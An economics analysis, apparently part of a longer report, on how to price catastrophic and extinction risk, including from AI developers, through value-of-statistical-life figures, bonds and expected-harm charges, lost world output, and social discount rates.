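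At 1.5, the distribution of income matters because a rich country raises the total by more than an equally large poor one lowers it. If everyone earned the world average, the total would be $5.6 quadrillion. Counting the roughly 340 million Americans separately from everyone else raises it to about $7.2 quadrillion, and separating the other rich countries would raise it somewhat further. Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's people, account for nearly half of the $7.2 quadrillion.

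Many people find that result offensive, and there is a good argument for using one figure for everyone. A lower VSL in a poor country mostly reflects how little money people have. If bonds were based on it, a developer could post a smaller bond by testing a dangerous system where incomes are low. US agencies ignore differences in income at home, and they generally ignore age too. The EPA tried using a 37 percent lower value for people over 65 but dropped it after a public outcry.

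The dollar figures also come closer together when each dollar is weighted by how much it matters to the person who has it. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, a dollar counts thirty times as much for someone with a thirtieth of US income, and a VSL of $333,000 becomes $10 million again.

The argument against a high figure is that it can hurt the people it is supposed to respect. A poor country that used $10 million per life would have to approve safety rules costing $5 million for each life saved, although its citizens might prefer to spend the money on clinics and schools. This objection is strong when the citizens pay for the safety and weaker when a foreign AI developer does. Even then, the citizens could lose if a large bond kept a useful product out of their country.

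A uniform $1.7 million per life would also treat everyone equally, and would give a total of $13.7 quadrillion. Justifying the full $82 quadrillion therefore takes a reason other than equal treatment for applying the price Americans put on risk to the whole world.

### Two published totals for extinction

Richard Posner calculated the cost of human extinction while considering whether an earlier particle collider, on Long Island, was worth running. Johnson reports that Posner started with wage studies that put the VSL at about $5 million and reduced it to $50,000. He multiplied that by six billion people to get $300 trillion, then doubled the total to $600 trillion as a rough allowance for later generations.

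Posner made the hundredfold cut because the collider's risk was only 1 in 10 million a year. When a danger is great, the payment people demand for accepting it rises faster than the risk. Posner reasoned that when the danger is tiny, the payment must fall faster than the risk, until people ask for nothing.

Johnson replies that a death is equally bad no matter how unlikely it was. If people ask for too little money to accept a tiny risk, they are misjudging the risk, and cost-benefit analysis ought to protect decisions from such mistakes. Restoring the value of $5 million per life gives $30 quadrillion for the six billion people then alive. The reference sum uses the same method with twice the value per life and 2.2 billion more people.

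| Basis | Value per person | Total for people alive |
|---|---|---|
| Posner, 6 billion people | $50,000 | $300 trillion |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | about $870,000 | about $7.2 quadrillion |
| Elasticity of 1 | $1.7 million | $13.7 quadrillion |
| Johnson, 6 billion people | $5 million | $30 quadrillion |
| Reference sum | $10 million | $82 quadrillion |
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | $116 quadrillion |

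Johnson is right about tiny risks. Someone who values small risks at $5 million per life would pay $500 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. If that chance is split into a thousand separate chances of 1 in 10 million, Posner's rate makes each worth half a cent, or $5 altogether. A company could therefore shrink its liability by a factor of a hundred by dividing a dangerous project into small pieces. Posner's total also applies only to risks as small as the collider's, because Posner would have had no reason to cut the value per life for a 1 in 10,000 risk.

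The calculation was also fragile in other ways. Posner put the collider's benefits at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion, and the expected harm at $500 million, for a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed two of the guesses, raising the benefit of the research by $100 million a year and lowering the value per life to $35,000. The result was a net gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have left out the doubling for later generations, but including it still leaves a net gain of about $950 million.

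### When the risk is large

Johnson's principle doesn't work for large risks. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the slope, at small risks, of the curve relating payment to risk. When the risk is large, the payment changes how much each further dollar matters to people, so the slope changes too.

Suppose someone has $1 million, counting everything they own and could borrow against future earnings, and values small risks at $10 million per life. Money is worth nothing to them after death, and while they live its usefulness rises with the tenth root of their wealth. The tenth root makes the small-risk rate ten times their wealth, as the example requires. If x is the most they would pay to remove a risk p, then being certain to live with x dollars less is exactly as good as keeping the money and facing the risk. Solving for x gives

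x = $1 million × (1 − (1 − p)^10)

The least they would accept to take on the same risk is

C = $1 million × (1 ÷ (1 − p)^10 − 1)

| Risk of death | Risk × $10 million | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,955 | $10,055 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $95,600 | $105,700 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $651,000 | $1.87 million |
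| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $999,000 | $1.02 billion |
| Certain | $10 million | $1 million | no sum is enough |

As the risk of death grows, the most that people with $1 million would pay to avoid it levels off at $1 million, which is all they have, while the least they would accept to bear it rises without limit. A different assumption about the usefulness of money would change the figures for large risks, but not the limit on payment. The two amounts are nearly equal at the small risks where economists measure the value of a statistical life (VSL), and Viscusi reports that labour market data support this.

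The $82 quadrillion figure is therefore a good basis for an expected-harm charge when the risk is about 1 in 100 or less, if one accepts a value of $10 million for every life. It is a poor estimate of the dollar value people would place on their own certain extinction. They couldn't pay that much to prevent it, since forty years of world output at the present level is only about $5 quadrillion, and they wouldn't accept it as compensation for dying.

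For larger risks, the size of the charge depends on whether people have a right to be safe. If they do, a developer that endangers them should pay what they would accept to bear the risk. At a 1 in 10 risk, that is nearly twice what simple multiplication gives. If the developer has a right to proceed, the relevant amount is what people would pay to stop it, which is about a third less than simple multiplication gives. A bond assumes the developer is responsible for the danger, so the higher amount fits better.

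### How much to spend against a 1 percent risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the VSL to work out how much a country should spend on making AI safer. He starts with what an American would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. At $10 million per life, this is $100,000, more than a year of US output per person. Spread over the ten to twenty years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to between 5 and 10 percent of income a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

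In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety until another dollar would do equal good in either use. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, then

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × L

- η is the percentage by which the risk of extinction falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent.
- δ is the risk of extinction.
- L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

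If η is set deliberately low at 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of income on safety.

The full model makes η depend on how much people have already spent. Its baseline is a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

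| Change from the baseline | Share of output spent each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| At most a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Value of a life is $15 million | 20.2% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with parameters drawn at random. The average share was 8.1 percent. In about a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Gilson notes that even 1 percent of US output is more than $310 billion a year.

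Those shares look too high. Over ten years, the baseline policy costs each American about $88,000 in lost consumption. It cuts the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to come from the model's units of time, because it compares the benefit with only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years.

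Counting all ten years has the same effect in the model as dividing the risk by ten. The best share of output to spend at a 1 percent risk then falls to zero. A 5 percent risk would justify spending 8.3 percent of output a year, and it would take a 10 percent risk to justify 15.8 percent. People who accept the survey medians Jones cites, 5 or 10 percent depending on the question's wording, still have a case for spending very large sums. The case at 1 percent is much weaker than Jones suggests.

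The error does not affect the figure of $100,000 per person, which is also the expected-harm charge for a 1 percent risk. At that rate, a developer would owe about $34 trillion for Americans alone, even if no amount of spending could make its system safer.

### Whether future wealth can make up for the risk

A developer might argue that the wealth its system creates will make up for the danger. The strength of that argument depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with θ. At θ = 1, each doubling of a person's income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as income rises, so enormous wealth adds little to an already comfortable life.

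Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare two futures. In one, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without advanced AI. In the other, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year but may first kill everyone. They calculate the largest risk of immediate extinction that a planner acting for humanity would accept for the faster growth, with future wellbeing discounted at 3 percent a year. The result depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The largest acceptable risk is about 45 percent when θ is 1, 0.28 percent when it is 1.5 and 0.001 percent when it is 2. They regard values of θ above 1 as the most realistic.

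Much of that drop comes from another assumption, the minimum level of consumption, at which life is no better than death. The published results match a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the minimum, which would put the minimum at roughly a dollar a year. When θ is 2, this makes one year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. The VSL implies about 4.5 years, because Jones's 180 years of consumption cover about 40 years of remaining life.

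The last column of the table shows what happens when the minimum is raised to match the VSL.

| θ | Acceptable risk as published | Years of consumption that a year of life is worth | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 432 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 10% |

Moving from θ = 1 to θ = 2 now reduces the acceptable risk by a factor of about six, compared with about 40,000 in the published results. A planner who trusts the VSL would accept much more risk than Growiec and Prettner conclude, provided the growth happens and everyone shares in it.

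Growiec and Prettner's other main finding, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, is more robust. At θ = 1, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction in the fast-growing future. With the higher minimum, the planner would still give up about 77 percent.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

More wage studies in poorer countries would improve the estimate of the world total most, because raising the income elasticity from 1 to 1.5 cuts that total roughly in half. Better evidence on the value of children's lives could also change the total, but by at most about 30 percent if a child's life is worth no more than twice an adult's. Neither kind of evidence would settle whether a bond should use one figure for everyone, which is a question of fairness.

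Pricing large risks requires different evidence. Firefighters who went to Kuwait received $500,000 a year, and a record of how many died would help put a price on the risk of an unusually dangerous job. But they were volunteers, so they probably accepted the risk for less than other people would. Surveys could ask a cross-section of the public what they would pay to remove risks of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and what they would accept to bear them. If the gap between the two amounts widened with the risk roughly as the theory predicts, regulators could use the results to set charges for risks above 1 percent.

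The surveys should also ask about extinction separately from personal death. Growiec and Prettner suspect that people tolerate a risk to themselves more readily than the same risk to humanity, partly because someone who dies while humanity survives may leave children behind. If people demanded twice as much compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction as for the same risk to themselves alone, the charge for the extinction risk would double from $82 billion to $164 billion.

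## Whether lost world output is a better measure

A regulator who distrusts the price put on a life could instead count the output a catastrophe would prevent or the wealth it would destroy. Both figures are far smaller than the reference sum of $82 quadrillion.

### What the world makes and what it owns

World output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is a flow, the value of the goods and services that people produce in a year. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on the IMF's October forecast, puts it at more than $128 trillion for 2026, slightly higher than the IMF's April forecast.

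Wealth is a stock, the value of what people own on a given day minus their debts. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* finds about $518 trillion of private wealth in 56 markets, which hold over 92 percent of the world's total. Private wealth worldwide is therefore at most about $563 trillion, or four to five years of world output. The reference sum is about 640 years of output, or roughly 150 times all private wealth.

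Adding lost output to lost wealth would count some losses twice, because a factory's price already reflects the profits its owner expects. Private wealth leaves out government property and future wages, and its dollar value can change for reasons unrelated to any danger. That value rose 10.8 percent in 2025, partly because the dollar fell against other currencies.

The bigger problem with using wealth as the measure is that people hold it so unevenly. By UBS's figures, about 1.6 billion adults own less than $10,000 each, for a total of $3.2 trillion. If a disease killed all of them, the wealth measure would put the loss at no more than $2,000 per death, and the measured loss would be even lower because most of their property would survive. Output has a milder version of the same bias, since the United States and China produce more than 42 percent of the world's total.

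### Why the gap is so wide

Part of the gap between the reference sum and world output comes from applying the American value of a statistical life (VSL) to everyone. But with VSL scaled to income, the total is $13.7 quadrillion, which is still about 107 years of world output. Someone with 40 years left to live will produce at most 40 years' worth of output at the present rate, so the scaled VSL is almost three times the value of that output.

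The rest of the gap arises because VSL measures what a person's life is worth to them, while output measures only what they produce. GDP includes a nurse's wages but not the value of her evenings with her children. A retired man may produce nothing for sale and still give up a great deal to stay alive. People also value what they consume at more than it costs them, since they buy food and shelter first and would pay far more for these if they had to.

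### Turning deaths into lost consumption

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck developed a way to put economic losses and deaths on one scale. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, treat a catastrophe as an event that permanently lowers everyone's consumption by some fraction. Consumption grows steadily until the event, drops, and then grows again from the lower level. They measure the threat by the largest share of consumption that society would give up, every year from now on, to remove it. For one threat on its own, and with their later assumptions about the size of the losses, that share is

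w = 1 − (1 − k ÷ r)^(1 ÷ (η − 1))

- w is the share of consumption that society would give up.
- k is the yearly frequency of the catastrophe, adjusted for its size and for people's dislike of risk.
- r is the rate at which the model discounts future consumption, 8 percent a year in their main case.
- η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, like θ in Growiec and Prettner's model. Their main case sets it at 3.

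For severe recessions that come every 13 years on average and cut consumption by an average of 12 percent, k is about 3 percent and w is 21 percent. That is probably too high, because the model makes every loss permanent, while historical studies find that about half of the lost output usually returns.

*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) also covers events that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. Its main example is the 1918 flu, which killed 4 to 5 percent of the population of Europe and the United States but had little effect on GDP. A bond sized by lost output would have been about as small as one for a minor accident. If a pandemic killed 4 percent of the world's population today, the loss from the 328 million deaths would be about $3.3 quadrillion at $10 million per death.

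To compare the two kinds of event, they calculate the permanent fall in everyone's consumption that would be as bad as the deaths:

fall = 1 − (1 + s × d × (η − 1))^(−1 ÷ (η − 1))

Here d is the share of the population that dies, and s is VSL as a multiple of a lifetime's consumption. In most studies, s is between 3 and 10, and Martin and Pindyck use 7. If η is 2, losing 5 percent of the population is as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption, and losing 10 percent is as bad as a 41 percent fall. A million deaths worldwide are as bad as a fall of about 0.085 percent, or roughly $110 billion a year if output stands in for consumption.

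When few people die, the formula gives approximately s × d whatever the value of η, so the result depends almost entirely on VSL. The formula breaks down for extinction. Setting d to 1 gives a fall in consumption of 87.5 percent when η is 2 and 74 percent when η is 3. The second result implies that living on about a quarter of normal consumption is no better than being dead, but Martin and Pindyck remark that most people would far prefer it to dying. Their conversion is therefore useful for a pandemic, but it can't give a believable income equivalent for extinction.

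### Several catastrophes and one income

In the less dangerous of Martin and Pindyck's two cases, a pandemic comes every 50 years on average and kills about 4 percent of the population. Removing that threat is worth around 10 percent of consumption a year. In the other case, where pandemics are twice as frequent, removing the threat is worth 18 percent. In 2018, even 5 to 10 percent of US consumption was around $1 trillion, while the budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion.

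These estimates depend heavily on VSL. Lowering s from 7 to 3 cuts them roughly in half. Martin and Pindyck also note that with an s of 7, the total value of all American lives is about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of the next 40 years of US GDP. They conclude that multiplying VSL by a large number of deaths overstates what society would pay to prevent them. This objection is weaker for a bond, because a bond can reflect the larger sum people would accept to bear the danger.

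The value of removing one threat also depends on which others remain. The table applies their formulas to the less dangerous case, with η set to 3.

| Threat removed | Share of consumption worth giving up each year |
|---|---|
| Pandemics, in a world without severe recessions | 6.3% |
| Pandemics, while severe recessions continue | 9.5% |
| Severe recessions, while pandemics continue | 23.8% |
| Both | 28.6% |

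Preventing pandemics is worth more when recessions continue, because recessions leave people poorer and each dollar then matters more to them. But removing both threats is worth less than 33.3 percent, the sum of their separate values, because society pays for both from the same income and paying to remove one leaves less for the other.

Martin and Pindyck show that this can overturn ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In one of their examples, society faces three catastrophes, and preventing each is worth more than it costs. Preventing the first brings by far the largest gain over its cost, so a society that could prevent only one should choose it. Preventing all three would be better still, but preventing only the second and third is best. If all the costs and benefits were much smaller, society should prevent all three. Jones's model of AI safety spending has the same budget constraint but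 includes only one threat.

An authority that charges developers for expected harm can ignore this problem when the charges are small, as they are for extinction risks of 1 in a million. At a risk of 1 in 100, each charge is several years of world output, and assessing charges separately no longer makes sense.

Charging each project separately also counts the same lives more than once. If ten unrelated projects each carry a 1-in-10 chance of extinction, their charges add up to $82 quadrillion. The chance that at least one of them kills everyone is about 65 percent, which makes the combined expected harm about $53 quadrillion.

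### What COVID-19 cost

COVID-19 did both kinds of damage. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), world output shrank by 2.7 percent in 2020 after growing by 3 percent the year before. Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated the total cost to the United States at more than $16 trillion, or about 90 percent of a year's GDP. In their *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*, they compare official forecasts of GDP through 2030 from before and after the pandemic began and find a difference of $7.6 trillion.

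A regulator who counted only lost output would have missed about $8.5 trillion, more than half of Cutler and Summers's total. That amount covered early deaths, lasting illness, and anxiety and depression. They valued anxiety and depression at about $20,000 per affected person per year.

Counting only deaths would also have missed most of the harm early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Economic Cost of COVID-19*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, gives a US toll of more than 240,000 deaths. At $10 million per life, that is $2.4 trillion, less than a third of the forecast loss of output. The toll later passed a million, which raised the value of the deaths above $10 trillion, more than the forecast loss of output.

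The output forecast from July 2020 was probably too pessimistic, since the US economy grew by 6.2 percent in 2021. *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022), an update by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, still put the total at about $16 trillion, with a range from $10 trillion to $22 trillion. The range was this wide even though the disaster had already happened and the US keeps good records.

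Some of the lost output also came from measures that saved lives. When a government closes restaurants to slow an infection, output falls and fewer people die. A bond sized only by lost output would therefore charge a developer more if the government protected its citizens than if it let them die. Adding VSL to lost output avoids that mistake but counts some of the loss twice, because VSL already includes the income a person would have lived on. The overlap is small when most of the dead are retired and most of the lost output comes from closed businesses. In an extinction, the overlap would be complete because there would be no survivors with separate income losses to count.

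### Matching the measure to the harm

The table compares four invented disasters, using output of $128 trillion for the world and $32.6 trillion for the United States. The lost-output figures cover only the first year.

| Disaster | Output lost | Deaths at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-day US blackout that halts half of output and kills 10,000 people | about $450 billion | $100 billion |
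| A million deaths worldwide, with no other disruption | about $16 billion | $10 trillion |
| A permanent loss of half of world output, with no deaths | $64 trillion | $0 |
| Extinction | $128 trillion | $82 quadrillion |

Lost output is the best starting point for a grid failure, but it needs adjusting. Factories may make up some of the lost production later by running extra shifts. GDP also counts the repair of a burnt-out transformer as new production, so the bond should also cover the value of destroyed equipment, which is a loss of wealth. Deaths need to be added separately, at the value of a statistical life (VSL), which makes the bond for this blackout at least $550 billion.

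Output is a poor measure of the harm from a million deaths. The $16 billion in the table is the loss if the dead had produced the world average, and 40 years of such losses would still total only about $620 billion, a sixteenth of the value at VSL. If most of the victims were elderly, the lost output might be close to zero. VSL is a much better measure, though it leaves out the grief of relatives, the suffering of people who fall ill and recover, and any harm to the wider economy.

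VSL would not count the harm from a collapse that left everyone alive but permanently poorer. Martin and Pindyck's original model suits that case because it treats the harm as a lasting fall in consumption.

For extinction, the choice of measure barely affects a full-value bond, since no developer could post either $128 trillion or $82 quadrillion. But under an expected-harm charge, a developer that posed a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would owe $128 million if the authority counted one year of world output and $82 billion if it counted lives.

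The smaller, output-based charge is hard to defend. Output matters because people use it, and a charge based on one year's world output would value each person at about $15,600. That is too little to deter a developer from risking lives, whether the risk is to one person or to everyone. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the better basis for small risks of extinction.

Counting one year of output is also arbitrary, since extinction would end production for good. The present value of all future output depends on the discount rate.

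## How the discount rate changes the value of a lost future

Someone who can earn 3 percent a year above inflation needs only about $97 today to have $100 next year. Economists call that $97 the present value of the later $100. For a sum X that arrives in t years, with a yearly discount rate r, the present value is

PV = X ÷ (1 + r)^t

The discount rate compounds, so its effect is small for harm next year and large for harm to later generations. The table shows the present value of a life valued at $10 million and lost in 200 years.

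| Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|
| 7% | $13 |
| 3% | $27,000 |
| 1% | $1.4 million |

At 7 percent, a company whose waste was certain to kill someone in 200 years would owe about the price of a sandwich.

### Adding up every future year

If the world produces Y next year and output then grows at a rate g, the present value of all future output is

Y ÷ (1 + r) + Y(1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)^2 + Y(1 + g)^2 ÷ (1 + r)^3 + ...

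Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r). If r is larger than g, the terms shrink and the endless sum comes to

PV = Y ÷ (r − g)

The next table sets Y at a round $120 trillion and growth at 2 percent. The last column is the expected-harm charge for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

| Discount rate | r − g | Value of all future output | Charge at one in a million |
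|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5% | $2.4 quadrillion | $2.4 billion |
| 3% | 1% | $12 quadrillion | $12 billion |
| 2.1% | 0.1% | $120 quadrillion | $120 billion |
| 2% or less | zero or less | no finite value | no finite charge |

At a discount rate of exactly 2 percent, each year adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. A rate of about 2.15 percent happens to give the reference sum of $82 quadrillion.

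The large totals come mostly from output in the distant future. At a 7 percent discount rate, less than 1 percent of the value comes from after the first century. The share is 38 percent at a 3 percent rate and 91 percent at 2.1 percent. Half of the $120 quadrillion total at 2.1 percent comes from after year 700, when steady 2 percent growth would have made output about a million times larger than it is now, which nobody has good reason to expect. The lack of a finite total at a 2 percent discount rate is therefore better evidence that growth can't continue forever than that the loss would be infinite.

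### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for choosing r comes from the work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who died in 1930:

r = δ + ηg

- δ is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly discount on wellbeing merely because it comes later.
- η is the measure from Martin and Pindyck's model of how quickly extra money loses value. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
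- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

The product ηg is the discount for rising wealth. If people get 2 percent richer each year and η is 1, an extra dollar does about 2 percent less good each year.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), guidance for British officials, set δ at 0.5 percent, η at 1 and g at 2 percent. It added 1 percent for "catastrophic risk", for a total rate of 3.5 percent. Officials must remove inflation from their figures before applying the rate.

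The rule also shows what determines the value of a lost future. If population stays constant, so that total output grows as fast as consumption per person, then

r − g = δ + (η − 1)g

When η is 1, growth cancels out and the value of all future output is Y ÷ δ. That is $24 quadrillion if δ is 0.5 percent and $120 quadrillion if δ is 0.1 percent.

### Why Stern and Nordhaus disagreed

Much of the disagreement between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over how fast to cut emissions came from the discount rate. In a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Stern called for large, immediate cuts. Nordhaus, who had built one of the first economic models of the climate, wanted cuts to start small and grow.

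| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| g | 1.3% | about 2% |
| r | 1.4% | about 5.5% |
| Present value of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | $249 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Value of all future output, at $120 trillion a year | $120 quadrillion | $3.4 quadrillion |

The difference in δ accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two rates, though people often describe the disagreement as being about δ. Raising Stern's δ to 1.5 percent reduces the $249 billion to $63 billion. Raising η to 2 as well reduces it to $18 billion, and then raising growth to 2 percent gives Nordhaus's $4.7 billion.

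Stern chose δ by asking what the present generation owes to later ones, while Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that his model would match the returns people earn on investments. Decker's *Should We Take Everything from the Old to Give to the Young?* connects the economist Martin Weitzman's review of Stern with a rule of thumb that sets δ, η and g at about 2 each, which makes r about 6 percent. Nordhaus argued that money spent on the climate could instead go into investments paying 5 or 6 percent, which would leave later generations richer. That is a good reason to compare the two uses of the money, but a weaker reason to discount a harm that no investment could repair, such as extinction, which would leave nobody to inherit the investments.

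The two methods now give closer rates than they used to, at least in Britain. Freeman and Groom (2026) reviewed the Treasury's rate at its request. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, they used an extended Ramsey rule to estimate a rate of 1.875 percent for risk-free benefits, while inflation-protected British government bonds paid about 2 percent. But the longest bond yield they report is for 40 years, and most of the value in the output formula comes after that.

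### Discounting people because they come later

After 200 years of 2 percent growth, the average person would be roughly 50 times richer than people today, so a dollar would do them less good. That is a reason to discount future dollars. But a positive δ implies that the person's death would also be less bad, and their wealth is no reason to think so.

Ramsey thought δ should be zero. In 1928 he called it ethically indefensible to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, and blamed the practice on weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed. He argued that distance in time correlates with facts that do matter, such as uncertainty about whether an effect will happen, but too roughly to justify a fixed yearly percentage. At 5 percent, an effect on someone's welfare next year counts for about 16,000 times as much as the same effect in 200 years.

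Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen later argued against the social discount rate. They ask readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra wanted another helping of dessert. At any ordinary discount rate, a death two thousand years later would have counted for less than the dessert. In *Caring about the Distant Future*, Cowen (2007) adds that a government can allow for the wealth of later people by giving less weight to benefits for the rich, whenever they live, so it doesn't need a separate discount for time.

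Generations also overlap. In *“Future generations” are already here* (Crooked Timber, 2012), the economist John Quiggin uses this overlap to argue against any utilitarian theory that discounts future wellbeing. A girl born this year may be alive in 80 years, but her grandfather will not be. Discounting wellbeing in 80 years therefore gives less weight to part of her life than to his, although both are alive now and most people think the government should treat them equally.

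Mogensen, however, suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that philosophers agree on a δ of zero partly because they overlook reasons that depend on who is acting. A mother may put her own child's welfare ahead of a stranger's without believing that the stranger matters less. Similarly, people might be entitled to care more about their children's generation than about one in the year 2500. Parfit had objected that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms, and that they would make δ fall over time. Mogensen finds neither objection convincing.

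The objection about grave harms is especially strong for a bond. A mother may buy her own child a better school, but she may not endanger a stranger's child to save the cost of a safety check. A developer that risks human extinction is imposing a harm, so partiality is a poor excuse for paying less.

A more practical defence of a positive δ is that a value near zero seems to require too much saving. In the simplest growth model, where savings earn a constant return R, the best share of income to save is (R − δ) ÷ (ηR). With a 4 percent return and Stern's values, people should save 97.5 percent of their income, an absurd result that the economist Partha Dasgupta used against Stern. But raising δ to 0.5 percent lowers the share only to 87.5 percent, while raising η to 2 instead lowers it to about 49 percent. This is therefore a better argument for a higher η than for counting later people's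 wellbeing less.

### The rising price of a life

The first table kept the value of a life at $10 million for 200 years, although VSL rises as people get richer. Jones points out that this rise makes a society less willing to accept dangerous technologies as its income grows. If VSL rises in step with 2 percent income growth, a life lost in 200 years will be worth about $525 million at the time, and its present value will be much higher than in the first table.

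| Discount rate | VSL stays at $10 million | VSL grows by 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $13 | $700 |
| 3% | $27,000 | $1.4 million |
| 1% | $1.4 million | $72 million |

In the bottom row, a later death counts for seven times as much as a death today because the row combines a 1 percent discount rate with 2 percent growth. Under the Ramsey rule, those assumptions are inconsistent if η is at least 1 and δ isn't negative, since 2 percent growth then gives a rate of at least 2 percent. A 1 percent rate should go with slower growth in incomes and VSL.

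The British government has long discounted health at 1.5 percent instead of 3.5 percent. HM Treasury explains that an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise, so the part of the discount rate that reflects rising incomes doesn't apply. York Health Economics Consortium also notes in *The Social Discount Rate Shift* that health can't be saved or traded like money. Freeman and Groom would drop the separate health rate, let the money value of health rise by about 2 percent a year, and discount it at the same rate as everything else. Under the old 3.5 percent rate, the two methods give nearly the same result.

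Discounting can also shrink the reference sum if the deaths would come later. Suppose an AI system released today might kill everyone in 30 years. At a 3 percent discount rate, the $82 quadrillion has a present value of $34 quadrillion if VSL stays fixed and $61 quadrillion if it grows by 2 percent a year. An authority that discounts a delayed disaster while holding VSL constant would undercharge the developer by almost half.

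### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

Weitzman showed that someone unsure of the right discount rate should average the present values, not the rates. Suppose the rate is either 1 percent or 3 percent forever, with equal odds. The loss in 200 years of a life valued at $10 million then has a present value of either $1.4 million or $27,000, an average of about $697,000. Discounting at the average rate of 2 percent would give $191,000. The single rate that produces $697,000 is 1.34 percent.

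That single rate falls as the harm moves further into the future, because the 3 percent case contributes less and less to the average. Freeman and Groom use the same two rates to calculate the following.

| Years until the harm | Equivalent discount rate |
|---|---|
| Very few | 2% |
| 10 | 1.95% |
| 50 | 1.76% |
| 100 | 1.57% |
| 1,000 | 1.07% |

The equivalent rate eventually approaches 1 percent, the lowest of the possible rates. This happens only if the uncertainty lasts. If a new rate were drawn at random every year, high and low years would largely cancel out and the equivalent rate would hardly fall.

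Averaging the value of all future output across possible discount rates can give an infinite result. If growth is 2 percent and the rate is equally likely to be 3 or 7 percent, the average value is $7.2 quadrillion. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the right rate is 2 percent forever, the average is infinite. The problem is smaller if the rate is low only because growth is low, since r − g then need not shrink. When η is 1, r − g equals δ, so uncertainty about growth does not affect the value.

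A declining δ would also make the discount rate fall. Some economists would allow the present generation to be impatient about its own wellbeing but not about anyone else's. Freeman and Groom show that a government following this approach can make choices on the next generation's behalf that the next generation would reverse. Suppose δ is 0.5 percent for 30 years and zero afterwards, on top of a 2 percent discount for wealth. A government can buy £100 that arrives in 40 years or, for the same price, £125 that arrives in 50 years. Today the later payment is worth more, about £39.60 against £38.70, so the government buys it. Thirty years on, the next generation applies its own δ of 0.5 percent and values the later payment at about £76 and the earlier one at about £78, so it would have preferred the earlier one.

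### The rates governments use

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the government's guide to analysing regulations. The 2003 version set discount rates of 3 percent, based on the return savers earned on government bonds, and 7 percent, based on the pre-tax return on private investment. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a default of 2 percent, up from 1.7 percent in its draft, according to Xie in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Bergeson and Hutton describe the method as almost identical to the 2003 one, with newer numbers, so the cut came more from falling interest rates than from a new view of how much later generations should count.

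EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that President Trump revoked the 2023 version in 2025 and brought back the old one. The discount rate for grants that help American towns prepare for disasters is back at 7 percent, according to a presentation by the consultancies Tidal Basin and Michael Baker (2026), who warn applicants to show stronger and more immediate benefits. The Office of Management and Budget also publishes a yearly list of discount rates, but only for leases and cost-effectiveness studies (OMB 2026).

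Britain, by contrast, cut its rate in 2026 from 3.5 percent, set in 2003, to 3 percent. University of York (2026) reports that the chancellor confirmed the change in the Budget, and that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The government will review the rate every five years.

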